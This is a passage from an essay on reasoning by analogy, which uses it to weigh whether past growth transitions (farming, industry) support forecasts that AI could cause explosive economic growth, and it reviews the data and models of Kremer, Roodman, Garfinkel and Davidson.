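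The main weakness of the test is that an argument can pass because its target is poorly understood. Only known absences count against an analogy, so a critical feature that nobody has looked for does not. The test also depends on explaining the source correctly. Although there is little dispute about why squares have the largest area, there is a great deal about why growth rose in eighteenth-century Britain, and a person who picks the wrong cause will also look for the wrong features in the target.

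### Rules and facts that cover both cases

Davies and Russell want an argument from analogy to provide more than a reason to keep an open mind. Their main example is two 1982 Ford Mustangs, John's and Bob's, with the same design and engine and in equally good condition. John's car is red and worth about $3,500. We can infer that Bob's car is also worth about $3,500, but not that it is red, because a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value but not its colour.

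Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a determination rule. In symbols, for any two cases x and y,

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

F stands for the factors that determine the outcome, and G for the outcome. The rule does not give the value of any car, so we still have to look at John's car to find out what Bob's is worth. Davies and Russell insist on this because if we had a formula for the price of any Mustang, we could apply it directly to Bob's car and would not need John's.

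A determination rule turns an argument from analogy into a proof, but we rarely have one. Medical researchers test new drugs on animals partly because they do not know all the factors that determine how a drug will affect people. One of the rules in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, that nationality determines native language, has "a few exceptions". Davies later proposed a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). Even a uniformity rule would be hard to establish for economic growth. An economist would need to list the factors that fix an economy's growth rate, and then show that AI takeoff matches a past transition on all of them.

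The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general test. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the world, the "fact of analogy", which covers both source and target. Once we have established that fact, the similarities are little more than a convenient way of describing it.

His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610, Galileo watched through a telescope as sunlight advanced across the moon's surface. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of the light, grew, and then joined it. Mountain tops on Earth likewise catch the sunrise while the plains below are still dark. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains too.

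According to Norton, what supports the conclusion is that the changing dark patches on the moon are shadows made by straight rays of sunlight. The Earth is just a familiar example of a body lit from one side. Galileo could have used a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The same fact also gives the height of the mountains. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the lit region carries on in a straight line until it hits the peak. If R is the moon's radius and d is the distance from the edge to the peak, then by Pythagoras the height is

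√(R² + d²) − R

Galileo saw peaks light up about a tenth of the moon's radius from its sunlit part. That implies they were about 0.5% of the radius high, or roughly five miles, though his own figure was four.

An analogy supports only the conclusions that follow from the similarity it rests on. Besides mountains, the moon has large dark depressions that look like seas on Earth, but they contain no water. The observer, the telescope and the two bodies compared were the same as in the argument about mountains, but the behaviour of shadows is evidence of the ground's shape, not of what fills the hollows.

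Engineers treat analogies much as Norton recommends. The Reynolds analogy compares how a fluid in a pipe loses momentum to friction with how it loses heat to the pipe wall. Its exact form is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to estimate heat transfer. They learned when they could rely on the analogy by taking measurements, and they could not have learned this by listing ways in which heat resembles momentum. The analogy fails for liquids and for smooth flow, and it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow.

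### What if the common fact is the thing in dispute?

Bartha accepts Norton's account of Galileo but objects that in many other analogies the common fact is what people are trying to discover. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain why hydrogen gives off light at only a few sharp frequencies. Some, including George Stoney, suggested that something in the gas vibrates like a violin string or a tuning fork, which would produce frequencies in whole-number ratios. Galileo knew from optics how shadows behave, but these physicists' only evidence that hydrogen behaved like a violin string was the analogy itself. The idea eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to look for the ratios. The argument about rectangles and boxes is similar, since a mathematician can see that the guess about cubes is promising without first knowing a theorem that covers both.

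Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, replies that Bartha has mistaken the purpose of his theory. The theory explains what makes an analogical inference good, he says, and scientists may use a good inference without being able to name the fact that supports it. If there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy. The lines in hydrogen's spectrum come from quantum jumps, which have nothing to do with vibrating strings, so Norton is willing to say that Stoney's inference had no support. He agrees that a partly formal account like Bartha's could be useful to people searching for good analogies.

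In practice, the two positions differ mainly in when we can use them. Only someone who already knows how hydrogen produces light can reach Norton's verdict on Stoney. A physicist in 1871 had to decide what to do without that knowledge, and a forecaster is in the same position. But Norton is right that Stoney's predictions could be reliable only if hydrogen behaved like a string. A sensible response is to state the supposed common fact openly and look for evidence of it that is independent of the analogy. For economic growth, that fact would be a law that governed past transitions and will also govern the effects of AI. People dispute whether such a law exists, so the argument from past transitions is closer to Stoney's than to Galileo's.

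### Worth investigating, or more probable?

Some of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "plausible". A plausible hypothesis can be one that deserves investigation, or one that has some degree of probability, which an analogy can raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the modal and probabilistic conceptions and advises keeping them apart.

In 1769, Joseph Priestley suggested that electrical force, like gravity, might weaken with the square of distance. Because gravity weakens this way, a hollow, uniform shell exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and experiments had found no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere. Priestley's analogy is best understood in the modal sense, because it gave a reason to test one law out of countless possible ones. It would be artificial to say that it raised the probability of an inverse-square law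 to 40%.

The two senses may also explain a disagreement about Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive and "not unplausible", because Reid concluded only that such life was possible. Mill dismissed it because we knew so little about the planets. Both could be right if Stebbing meant that the question deserved attention and Mill meant that the argument provided little evidence about the answer.

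A hypothesis can be worth pursuing even when the analogy gives no reason to think it true. Nyrup argues this in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, using a 1930s model that treated the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid. Physicists could not calculate the behaviour of the more than two hundred particles in a uranium nucleus one by one, but they could calculate the behaviour of drops, which are also made of many particles that attract each other. In 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the model to explain how a uranium nucleus could split. *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, a preprint on the same case, argues that the analogy mattered because it let physicists apply a method they already understood to a new problem.

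Whether a scientific idea deserves pursuit also depends on costs and benefits, as Duerr and Fischer (2025) emphasise in *Rationally warranted promise*. Suppose a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, a test costs $1 million, and learning that the hypothesis is true would be worth $1 billion. The test's expected benefit is $10 million, so it is well worth running even though the hypothesis is almost certainly false.

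Forecasts need the probabilistic sense, and Bartha's test does not supply a likelihood ratio. Passing it may justify a research programme or some contingency planning. It cannot justify saying that explosive growth has a 30% chance, or that it has twice the chance we gave it last year. (There is a further puzzle about how an analogy can change a probability at all when it contains only facts we already knew.)

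### How historical scientists test their comparisons

Archaeologists and evolutionary biologists cannot rerun the past, so they have had to work out which comparisons to trust. Archaeologists often use ethnographic analogy, interpreting the remains of a past society by comparison with a living one. For example, pots made by the Moche people in the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Modern Peruvian potters who share a kiln use such marks to identify their own pots, so the ancient marks probably showed ownership too.

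Some archaeologists think that analogies of this kind can suggest hypotheses but never support them. The philosopher Adrian Currie disagrees. In *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading*, he argues that biologists reason in the same way about extinct animals and are often right to do so. Whether a particular comparison is good evidence depends on details we can investigate.

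One of his cases is *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative of ours that stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its ancestors may have been larger and shrunk on the island, as elephants did there. The objection to this idea was that its brain was too small. In the usual model of dwarfing, animals become smaller by stopping their growth earlier. Since the brain finishes growing before the rest of the body, a dwarf should have a fairly large brain for its size. The brain of *Homo floresiensis* was about half as big as this model predicted.

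Weston and Lister tested the model on other dwarfs by comparing two lineages of extinct pygmy hippos and an extinct pygmy elephant with their full-sized relatives. The model's prediction about brain size failed there too, so *Homo floresiensis* could still have descended from large-bodied ancestors. Currie cautions that these few cases show only that the model does not always hold. To say more, we would need further cases, especially among primates, whose bodies develop more like ours.

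Currie separates arguments from similar cases, like the one about the hippos, from arguments that follow a single line of descent. To infer an ancestor's trait from its living descendants, we need to know how easily the trait changes and how much time has passed. Archaeologists interpret South African rock art partly through the religious practices of the San people, who still live in the region. The San do not paint on rock today, but their culture may be continuous with that of painters 3,000 years ago. Interpreting European cave paintings that are over 20,000 years old in the same way is much riskier, because there is no such continuity.

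Economic forecasts use both kinds of argument. A forecaster who projects 150 years of steady 2% growth forward relies on continuity, and should ask how stable that rate is and how far ahead it can be extended. A forecaster who cites the transitions to farming and industry relies on similar cases, and should ask how many there are, whether they are independent, and whether they are similar in the respects that matter.

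Weak comparisons can still contribute to a strong case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Currie and the philosopher of archaeology Alison Wylie combine analogies of moderate strength with other kinds of evidence. This works best when the lines of evidence would not all go wrong for the same reason. Three analogies that depend on the same doubtful population estimates provide little more support than one. In *Ethnographic analogy from the Pacific*, Ravn recommends giving differences and relevance as much attention as similarities, so that archaeologists can revise an analogy in light of new finds without having to abandon it.

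### Four questions for any growth analogy

Bartha's approach is the most useful starting point for forecasting, because we can apply it before we know the outcome. Norton also requires evidence of the common fact, and Currie adds practical checks for historical cases. Together they suggest four questions.

1. What connects the features in the source? For a growth analogy, this means explaining how the change in production led to faster growth, with evidence beyond the fact that one followed the other.
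2. Which features does that connection need? If growth rose because extra output fed extra people, who then had extra ideas, every link in that chain is a critical feature. The use of steam or the move to towns may not be.
3. Are any of those features known to be missing in the target? One known absence defeats the argument unless something else can do the same job. A feature that nobody has checked leaves the argument standing, but weak.
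4. Which conclusion does the connection license? It may support a rise in growth without giving its size, its date, the length of any warning or the distribution of the gains. We should also ask whether it makes the conclusion more probable or only worth investigating.

The discovery of a painkiller shows how to apply the questions. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S shape, which pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain.

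In the source case, morphine produced both the curled tail and pain relief, which suggested that a single action on the body caused both. For the argument to work, the curled tail had to be a sign of that action and not a side effect that many drugs share. Schaumann knew of nothing that counted against this, and meperidine's chemical structure was similar to morphine's. The analogy therefore gave him a good reason to test meperidine for pain relief, but he could not infer from it the right dose or how strong the drug would be compared with morphine. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

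## Is the historical record good enough to argue from?

An argument from past economic transitions starts from claims about how fast the world economy grew thousands of years ago, when nobody was measuring it. If those claims are wrong, it makes no difference how closely AI resembles farming or industry. Schaumann's argument about meperidine had a firmer starting point, because nobody doubted that morphine relieves pain.

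### Where the early figures come from

For dates before about 1800, economic historians estimate world output by multiplying a guess at the world's population by a guess at income per person. Roodman sets income at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, which is roughly subsistence. He builds on the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, which put average income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. For the dates in between, he assumes income rose and fell with population.

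Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, income per person in such a series grows by a factor of 1.4, or half a doubling. Population grows about a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings. The early "output" figures therefore mostly reflect population.

The income figures add little, and some of them are probably wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but Roodman points out that average world income in his own series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. De Long instead applied to prehistory a relationship from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 of extra income. His method has income rising between the years 1 and 1000, when Maddison's figures show a fall.

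The population figures are also guesses, based on ancient censuses and estimates of how many people each kind of farming could feed. Published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. A database that climate modellers use lists an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked into the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a well-known paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, they all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

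Hanson replaced the oldest data with two newer estimates. One of them, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the source's figures for inhabited area (34.5 million square kilometres) and population density (0.28 people per square kilometre) and got 9.65 million people. The narrow range of Hanson's final forecast depends partly on the half-million estimate.

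Even a moderate error can reverse the pattern. Kremer's series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averaged 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher and well within the 75% margin, growth averaged 0.042% before and 0.034% after, which is a slowdown. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks growth probably did accelerate, but in a comment on Garfinkel's post he provisionally accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to settle the matter. He and Garfinkel agree that growth rose a great deal in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

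### Three readings of the same record

A record this loose is compatible with at least three accounts of what happened.

The first is Hanson's series of distinct growth modes. The second is a single hyperbolic acceleration that includes the farming and industrial revolutions and is driven throughout by feedback between population and ideas.

The third reading is that growth followed no steady pattern before industrialization. Populations boomed and crashed, and over the long run they could grow only as fast as land, climate and technique allowed. Growth rose permanently when something eased that limit. Garfinkel considers a version of this the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth.

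### Testing the hyperbola

Most of the statistical work concerns the second reading. Its basic equation is

g = s·y^B

where y is the size of the population or the economy, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B above zero, y reaches infinity at some finite date T, and the growth rate at an earlier date t is

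g = 1 / (B × (T − t))

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reaches an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Kremer's 1993 paper was the first to test the idea with proper statistics. He took population estimates going back a million years, calculated the growth rate between each date and the next, and regressed it on the population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports two of his estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. Either would mean that the growth rate slightly more than doubled whenever population doubled.

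Roodman objects that Kremer treats each growth figure as an exact prediction plus a separate error, even though the effects of a shock carry forward. An epidemic that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people to invent things for generations afterwards. Roodman's model therefore adds random shocks at every moment and calculates their effects on later growth, which gives a probability distribution for output at each date. For world product since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's figures and a simpler method, and its result is equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

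In Roodman's preferred fit, the median date for infinite output is 2047. He does not expect output to become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either speed up enormously or collapse.

He also checked whether bad data could explain the result. Lowering all the early figures in line with their margins of error gives a B of 0.49 and a date of 2050, and raising them gives 0.62 and 2043. This is reassuring if the early figures are all too high or all too low, but the check does not cover an error in one figure relative to its neighbours, such as the population in the year 1.

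The fit has a more serious problem. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, the model gave a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as it was in 1820. One such result would be unremarkable, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also high relative to the model's predictions, and since 1960 it has fallen lower and lower within the predicted range. The model assumes that shocks are independent, so long runs like these should be rare. Roodman accepts that his model cannot explain the apparent episodes as noise, and that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

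Garfinkel goes further, concluding from several archaeological datasets as well as Kremer's that there is very little support for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century, and that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. His regression on population estimates up to 1700 gave plausible values of B from about −0.2 to 0.5.

The first of Roodman's two replies is that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, as Kremer found, when the important question is whether it is above zero. Even with a B of 0.55, growth accelerates without limit. Roodman is right about this, but Garfinkel's range also includes zero, so those estimates do not establish that growth accelerated before industrialization.

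The second reply is that most of this literature, including Hanson's paper, never states an error model, which is an assumption about how the real figures differ from the curve. Without one, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline (Roodman's example), because we can attribute whatever it misses to error. With one, we can calculate how probable the data are under each of two curves and take the ratio, called a likelihood ratio. Hanson's comparison of average errors does not do this.

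Roodman is right about the method, but no error model can correct figures that were originally guesses. He concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than an argument in words.

Some of the disagreement is about what to believe before looking at the data. Christiano thinks continuous acceleration is more plausible at that stage because a series of exponentials has more adjustable numbers. He adds that people take separate modes seriously mainly because of a popular impression that there were two revolutions, which is the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel answers that foraging, farming and industrial societies differed in fundamental ways. He also notes that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size, and that growth can surge once a country removes an obstacle such as bad government. This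 is evidence that ceilings on growth exist, although these countries could copy richer ones.

### Did farming make populations grow faster?

Archaeologists can study the transition to farming without relying on the old population guesses. People leave behind charcoal, bones and other organic waste, which archaeologists can radiocarbon date. If a region has more dated remains from one century than from another, more people probably lived there in the first. But according to *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates*, waste grows more slowly than population.

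Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correcting for the loss of older remains to decay, they found that the population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, a rate that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same rate. Kelly suggested to Wyoming Public Media, in *UW Archeologists Co-Author Study Challenging Common Knowledge On Population Growth*, that the only big change in human population history may have come in the nineteenth century, which would leave people who argue from two past transitions with only one.

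However, the method may be unable to detect the difference it is used to find. Tallavaara and Jørgensen point out in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020) that recent forager populations have often grown by 1–3% a year. At even 1%, a band of 100 would number in the billions within 2,000 years, so crashes must have wiped out most of the growth. Tax records of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show this pattern of rapid growth and sudden decline.

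Tallavaara and Jørgensen then simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and applied the usual radiocarbon method. The booms and crashes disappeared, and only the slow change in average population remained. On their account, the 0.04% for foragers measures how quickly the land's capacity to support people was rising, and is little evidence of how fast people could multiply. This fits the third reading well.

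*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014), however, found that both cemeteries and radiocarbon dates point to faster population growth after farming arrived. The cemeteries contain a larger share of young skeletons, a sign of more births. But more births bring faster growth only if deaths do not keep up, and skeletons do not show the death rate. Zahid and colleagues calculate that a population with the death rates of modern foragers would grow by 0.04% a year at 4.11 births per woman. At 4.15, it would grow twice as fast.

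In some regions, farming brought a burst of population growth that did not last. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) describes a population in the central Mediterranean that grew from about 8,100 years ago, peaked some 600 years later, and then declined for about a thousand years. According to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021), population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after rice farming began there.

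In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) modelled competition between the two groups and found that incoming farmers came to outnumber foragers after about 175 years in eastern Iberia, 417 in Kyushu and 458 in Denmark. This is useful evidence about how quickly farmers replaced foragers. It is weaker evidence that farmers multiplied faster, because the farmers' estimated growth includes migration, and because the researchers assumed from the start that farmers grew by 1.5–3.5% a year and foragers by 0.1–2.2%.

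The timing also varied by region. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, date the main population shift to about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia, where people were still foraging. Within each region they find several waves, in which growth sped up as the population rose, then slowed. They selected periods of expansion before fitting their model, which makes acceleration easier to find. If the waves are real, though, a smooth global curve may come from adding up many uneven regional histories.

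Farming eventually allowed far more people to live on the same land, but the evidence that it permanently raised the population growth rate is much weaker. The rate must have risen at some point, because if it had always been 0.04% a year, a population of a billion in 1800 would imply only a handful of people 50,000 years ago. However, Zahid and colleagues suggest that global climate may have regulated growth among both foragers and farmers. If the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age caused the increase, farming is not an example of a new method of production raising growth.

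### When did industrial growth begin?

The evidence for industry is far better, at least for England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity, which is output for a given amount of land, labour and capital, from 1250 to 1870. Their method relies on wages and population, two of the best-recorded quantities of the period. When land is fixed and productivity does not change, more workers means lower wages. In their simplest version,

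log wage = constant − α × log population + log productivity

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to the economy. By 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had not risen in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which is possible only if productivity is growing.

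Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth therefore began well before the factories, and even before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, to which some historians attribute it.

All three versions of *When Did Growth Begin?* put the start of growth at 1600, but their estimates of the growth rate differ. The March 2021 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gives 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810, twice the later estimate. Another draft gives 3% for 1600 to 1760 and 6% after that.

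The break around 1810 looks less sharp when Bouscasse and colleagues account for the declining importance of land. Steam power meant that energy no longer had to come from fields and forests, so land mattered less and a growing population held wages down less. In their estimates, this change explains much of the faster growth in output, and the jump in productivity is smaller.

These results give some support to each reading. Two rises about two centuries apart could be a slow change of mode or a stretch of a hyperbola, and the declining importance of land looks like the removal of a ceiling. The absence of growth before 1600 does not rule out the hyperbola, because the growth implied by Kremer's population data for 1200 to 1500 is slow enough to fall within the margin of error.

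### Why did growth stop accelerating?

The world economy's growth rate kept rising until the middle of the twentieth century. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots how long the world economy took to double. Until around 1960, the points fall close to a straight line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century, but later points depart from it.

With B at 0.55 and infinite output in 2047, and ignoring shocks, the formula above gives a growth rate for 2019 of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, which is more than twice the actual rate. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so adding nineteen years of data made the predicted date sixteen years later.

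Defenders of the hyperbola point out that extra output no longer leads to extra people. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that in the most plausible models new ideas become harder to find, so an exponentially growing population produces only exponential growth.

This explanation is reasonable, since the fall in births is well documented. But it is an extra assumption, and forecasters who had extended the curve in 1950 would have been badly wrong. It also doesn't explain why, as Roodman notes, American income per person kept growing steadily while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He thinks economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

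If history consists of distinct modes, we should expect steady growth within each one, and the slowdown is much less puzzling. It is still a problem for Hanson's preferred fit, in which growth should now be climbing towards 12%.

The third reading fits the slowdown most easily. On this reading, industry lifted one limit on growth, and growth then reached another, such as the number of people available to do research. But nobody who holds this view predicted where the new limit would be. The view could therefore fit almost any growth record, so fitting this one gives it little support.

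### Which conclusions hold on all three readings?

| | Distinct modes | Hyperbolic growth | Irregular growth under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth could accelerate again | Yes, if a faster mode is possible | Yes, if extra output again leads to more ideas | Yes, if something lifts the present ceiling |
| By how much, and when | Doubling in weeks, probably within a century (Hanson) | Without limit, around 2047 (Roodman) | No forecast |
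| With how much warning | A few years of rising growth (Hanson) | About 55 years from 3% growth to 30% | No forecast |
| How widely the gains spread | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast |

Only the first conclusion, that growth rates can change greatly and stay changed, holds on every reading of the historical record. Even if farming never raised the long-run growth rate, growth certainly rose between 1600 and 1900, and that one case is enough to support the conclusion.

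The size and date of any further acceleration, and the length of the warning, depend on which reading we choose. The 55 years in the table come from the same formula with B at 0.55, but in Hanson's sketch of the next transition the same rise takes a few years. None of the readings shows who would gain, because the data are totals for the whole world.

The conclusion that survives is the one that matters most to some people in this debate. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses the record mainly to counter the view that a growth explosion would break a firm historical pattern and that we should therefore demand exceptional evidence before expecting one. He thinks the record is good enough for this whether it shows accelerating growth or a series of growth modes. Christiano says he concludes from history only that a takeoff may or may not come soon, and that he would say the same if Garfinkel were right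 about everything they disagree on.

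## Which similarities between AI and earlier transitions matter?

To draw conclusions about AI from past rises in economic growth, we need to know what caused those rises. Economists have proposed several causes, which support different conclusions.

### Similarities without a mechanism

Many comparisons point out similarities between AI and earlier transitions without identifying a cause. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) compare AI to writing, the printing press and the steam engine. They describe it as a general-purpose technology for thinking, note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, and conclude that AI is bringing a change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

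Being general-purpose isn't enough for a technology to speed up growth. Electricity and computers are general-purpose, yet output per person at the frontier grew at a steady rate of about 2% a year while they spread. AI may well be general-purpose too, but that alone doesn't show that it will speed up growth. Calling AI "disruptive" is even less informative, because upheaval can happen with or without faster growth. People also point out that growth was roughly steady before industrialisation, as it is now. Nobody thinks the steadiness caused the acceleration that followed, so it gives no reason to expect another.

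Fang and colleagues offer a formula in which AI multiplies people's mental capacity and their effort. Suppose AI doubles both, and their exponents sum to 0.7. Output then rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly five percentage points to annual growth. The boost would then end, because nothing in the formula turns higher output into more capacity or effort. They call the change a revolution if the gain exceeds a threshold, but don't give the threshold a value.

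### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposes a mechanism by which a larger population speeds up technological progress. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast, and everyone can use the improvements.

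Kremer combines this with Malthus's assumption that technology limits population.

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. It therefore settles at the largest size that the technology can support. If land's share of income, 1 − α, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
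3. Technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is each person's inventiveness.
4. Population therefore grows at a rate of g × p / (1 − α), which is proportional to population itself.

This produces hyperbolic growth. The old population figures are too unreliable to confirm it, but Kremer has a second test that requires only a rough ranking of regions. When the last ice age ended, rising seas largely cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island, which is small. If these regions started with similar population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have been ahead by 1500.

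The regions' technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The Old World had the most advanced technology and almost five people per square kilometre. The Americas had farming, cities and about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that this exact order would have had a 1 in 120 chance if technology were unrelated to initial population.

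That figure overstates the evidence, because few people believe the order was random. Large regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more species suitable for domestication than Australia. Such differences in species would produce much the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference, so the ranking hardly favours one explanation over the other. Kremer's equation also predicts population density poorly. With the Old World's density as a benchmark, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual figure.

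Tasmania provides more specific evidence, because its people once made bone tools and then lost the skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich concluded from a mathematical model that the island's population had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills (Per Square Mile, *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*, 2012). A lack of suitable crops can't easily explain why people stopped making tools they already had.

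Evidence also supports the other half of the mechanism, in which better production leads to more people. Ashraf and Galor (2008) found that between 1 and 1500 CE, societies with more productive land and an earlier start to farming had denser populations.

One objection to Kremer's argument is that the most populous countries did not industrialise first. China had about 160 million people in 1600, whereas the United Kingdom had about 11 million in 1780. Kremer replies that ideas spread between countries, so his mechanism applies to a connected region as a whole and does not predict which country will lead. This is a fair reply, but it means that population cannot explain why the break came in Britain. Kremer thinks that each person's research may have become more productive around 1800, and Davidson accepts that important structural changes happened then.

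### Could AI restore the loop?

Kremer's loop requires researchers to produce ideas, ideas to raise output, and output to lead to more researchers. The last link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI systems able to do human work, including research, would restore it, because people could spend extra output on more of these systems.

This is the best argument from past transitions to AI. It uses one mechanism to explain both ten thousand years of rising growth and the recent steady growth, and it identifies what is missing today and what could replace it.

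Ordinary machines need people to use them, so they have not restored the loop. Davidson imagines producing more and more laptops and handing them out around the world. Output would rise at first, but eventually nobody would be left to use the next laptop. If AI could do the work of both the laptop and its user, this limit would disappear.

Growth would then accelerate because of what economists call increasing returns. If we built a copy of every factory and staffed the copies with a second workforce of AI systems, output would double, and it would more than double if technology had also improved in the meantime.

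Suppose the first doubling of machines and AI workers takes ten years of investment, and that technology improves by 10% with each doubling. If people always invest the same share of output, the next doubling takes 9.1 years, the one after that 8.3, and so on. An endless series of these doublings would take only 110 years, so the growth curve, if extended, reaches infinity at a finite date. A real economy would run into some limit first.

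The argument depends on whether AI can supply each part of the loop. AI already contributes to research, and Trammell and Korinek cite the protein-folding system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. It is less clear whether more AI researchers would produce enough ideas, since ideas seem to become harder to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling all machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raised output by more than about 60%.

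Their calculation assumes that AI does the work in factories and offices as well as in laboratories. Trammell and Korinek consider the case where AI automates only research. On a standard estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, the long-run growth rate of technology would rise by half, which is far from explosive. They add that AI researchers might face less steeply diminishing returns than people do, and that faster research could lead sooner to machines that can do everything else. Still, the loop needs something close to AI doing nearly all work, which is a stronger assumption than AI doing research.

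Output would also lead to more workers in a different way. In farming societies, well-fed families had more surviving children, whereas AI systems multiply only if somebody pays for them. In some models that Trammell and Korinek review, an invention earns money only until a better one replaces it, so faster progress makes research less profitable and slows growth. The old loop between output and population also broke because people used their wealth differently, and owners of AI might likewise prefer to consume the gains. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about saving, such consumption would not stop the acceleration once machines did all the work of production.

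Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, extra researchers would help less than Davidson expects. He checked several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, and would have stopped accelerating without that rise even if ideas had remained easier to find. These results support his account, but the models already assume the loop.

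Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI can do all human work. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against putting much confidence in that figure. For such estimates, history offers some evidence that a loop of this kind speeds up growth, but evidence that AI can replace people in the loop has to come from studying AI.

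### Escaping a fixed input

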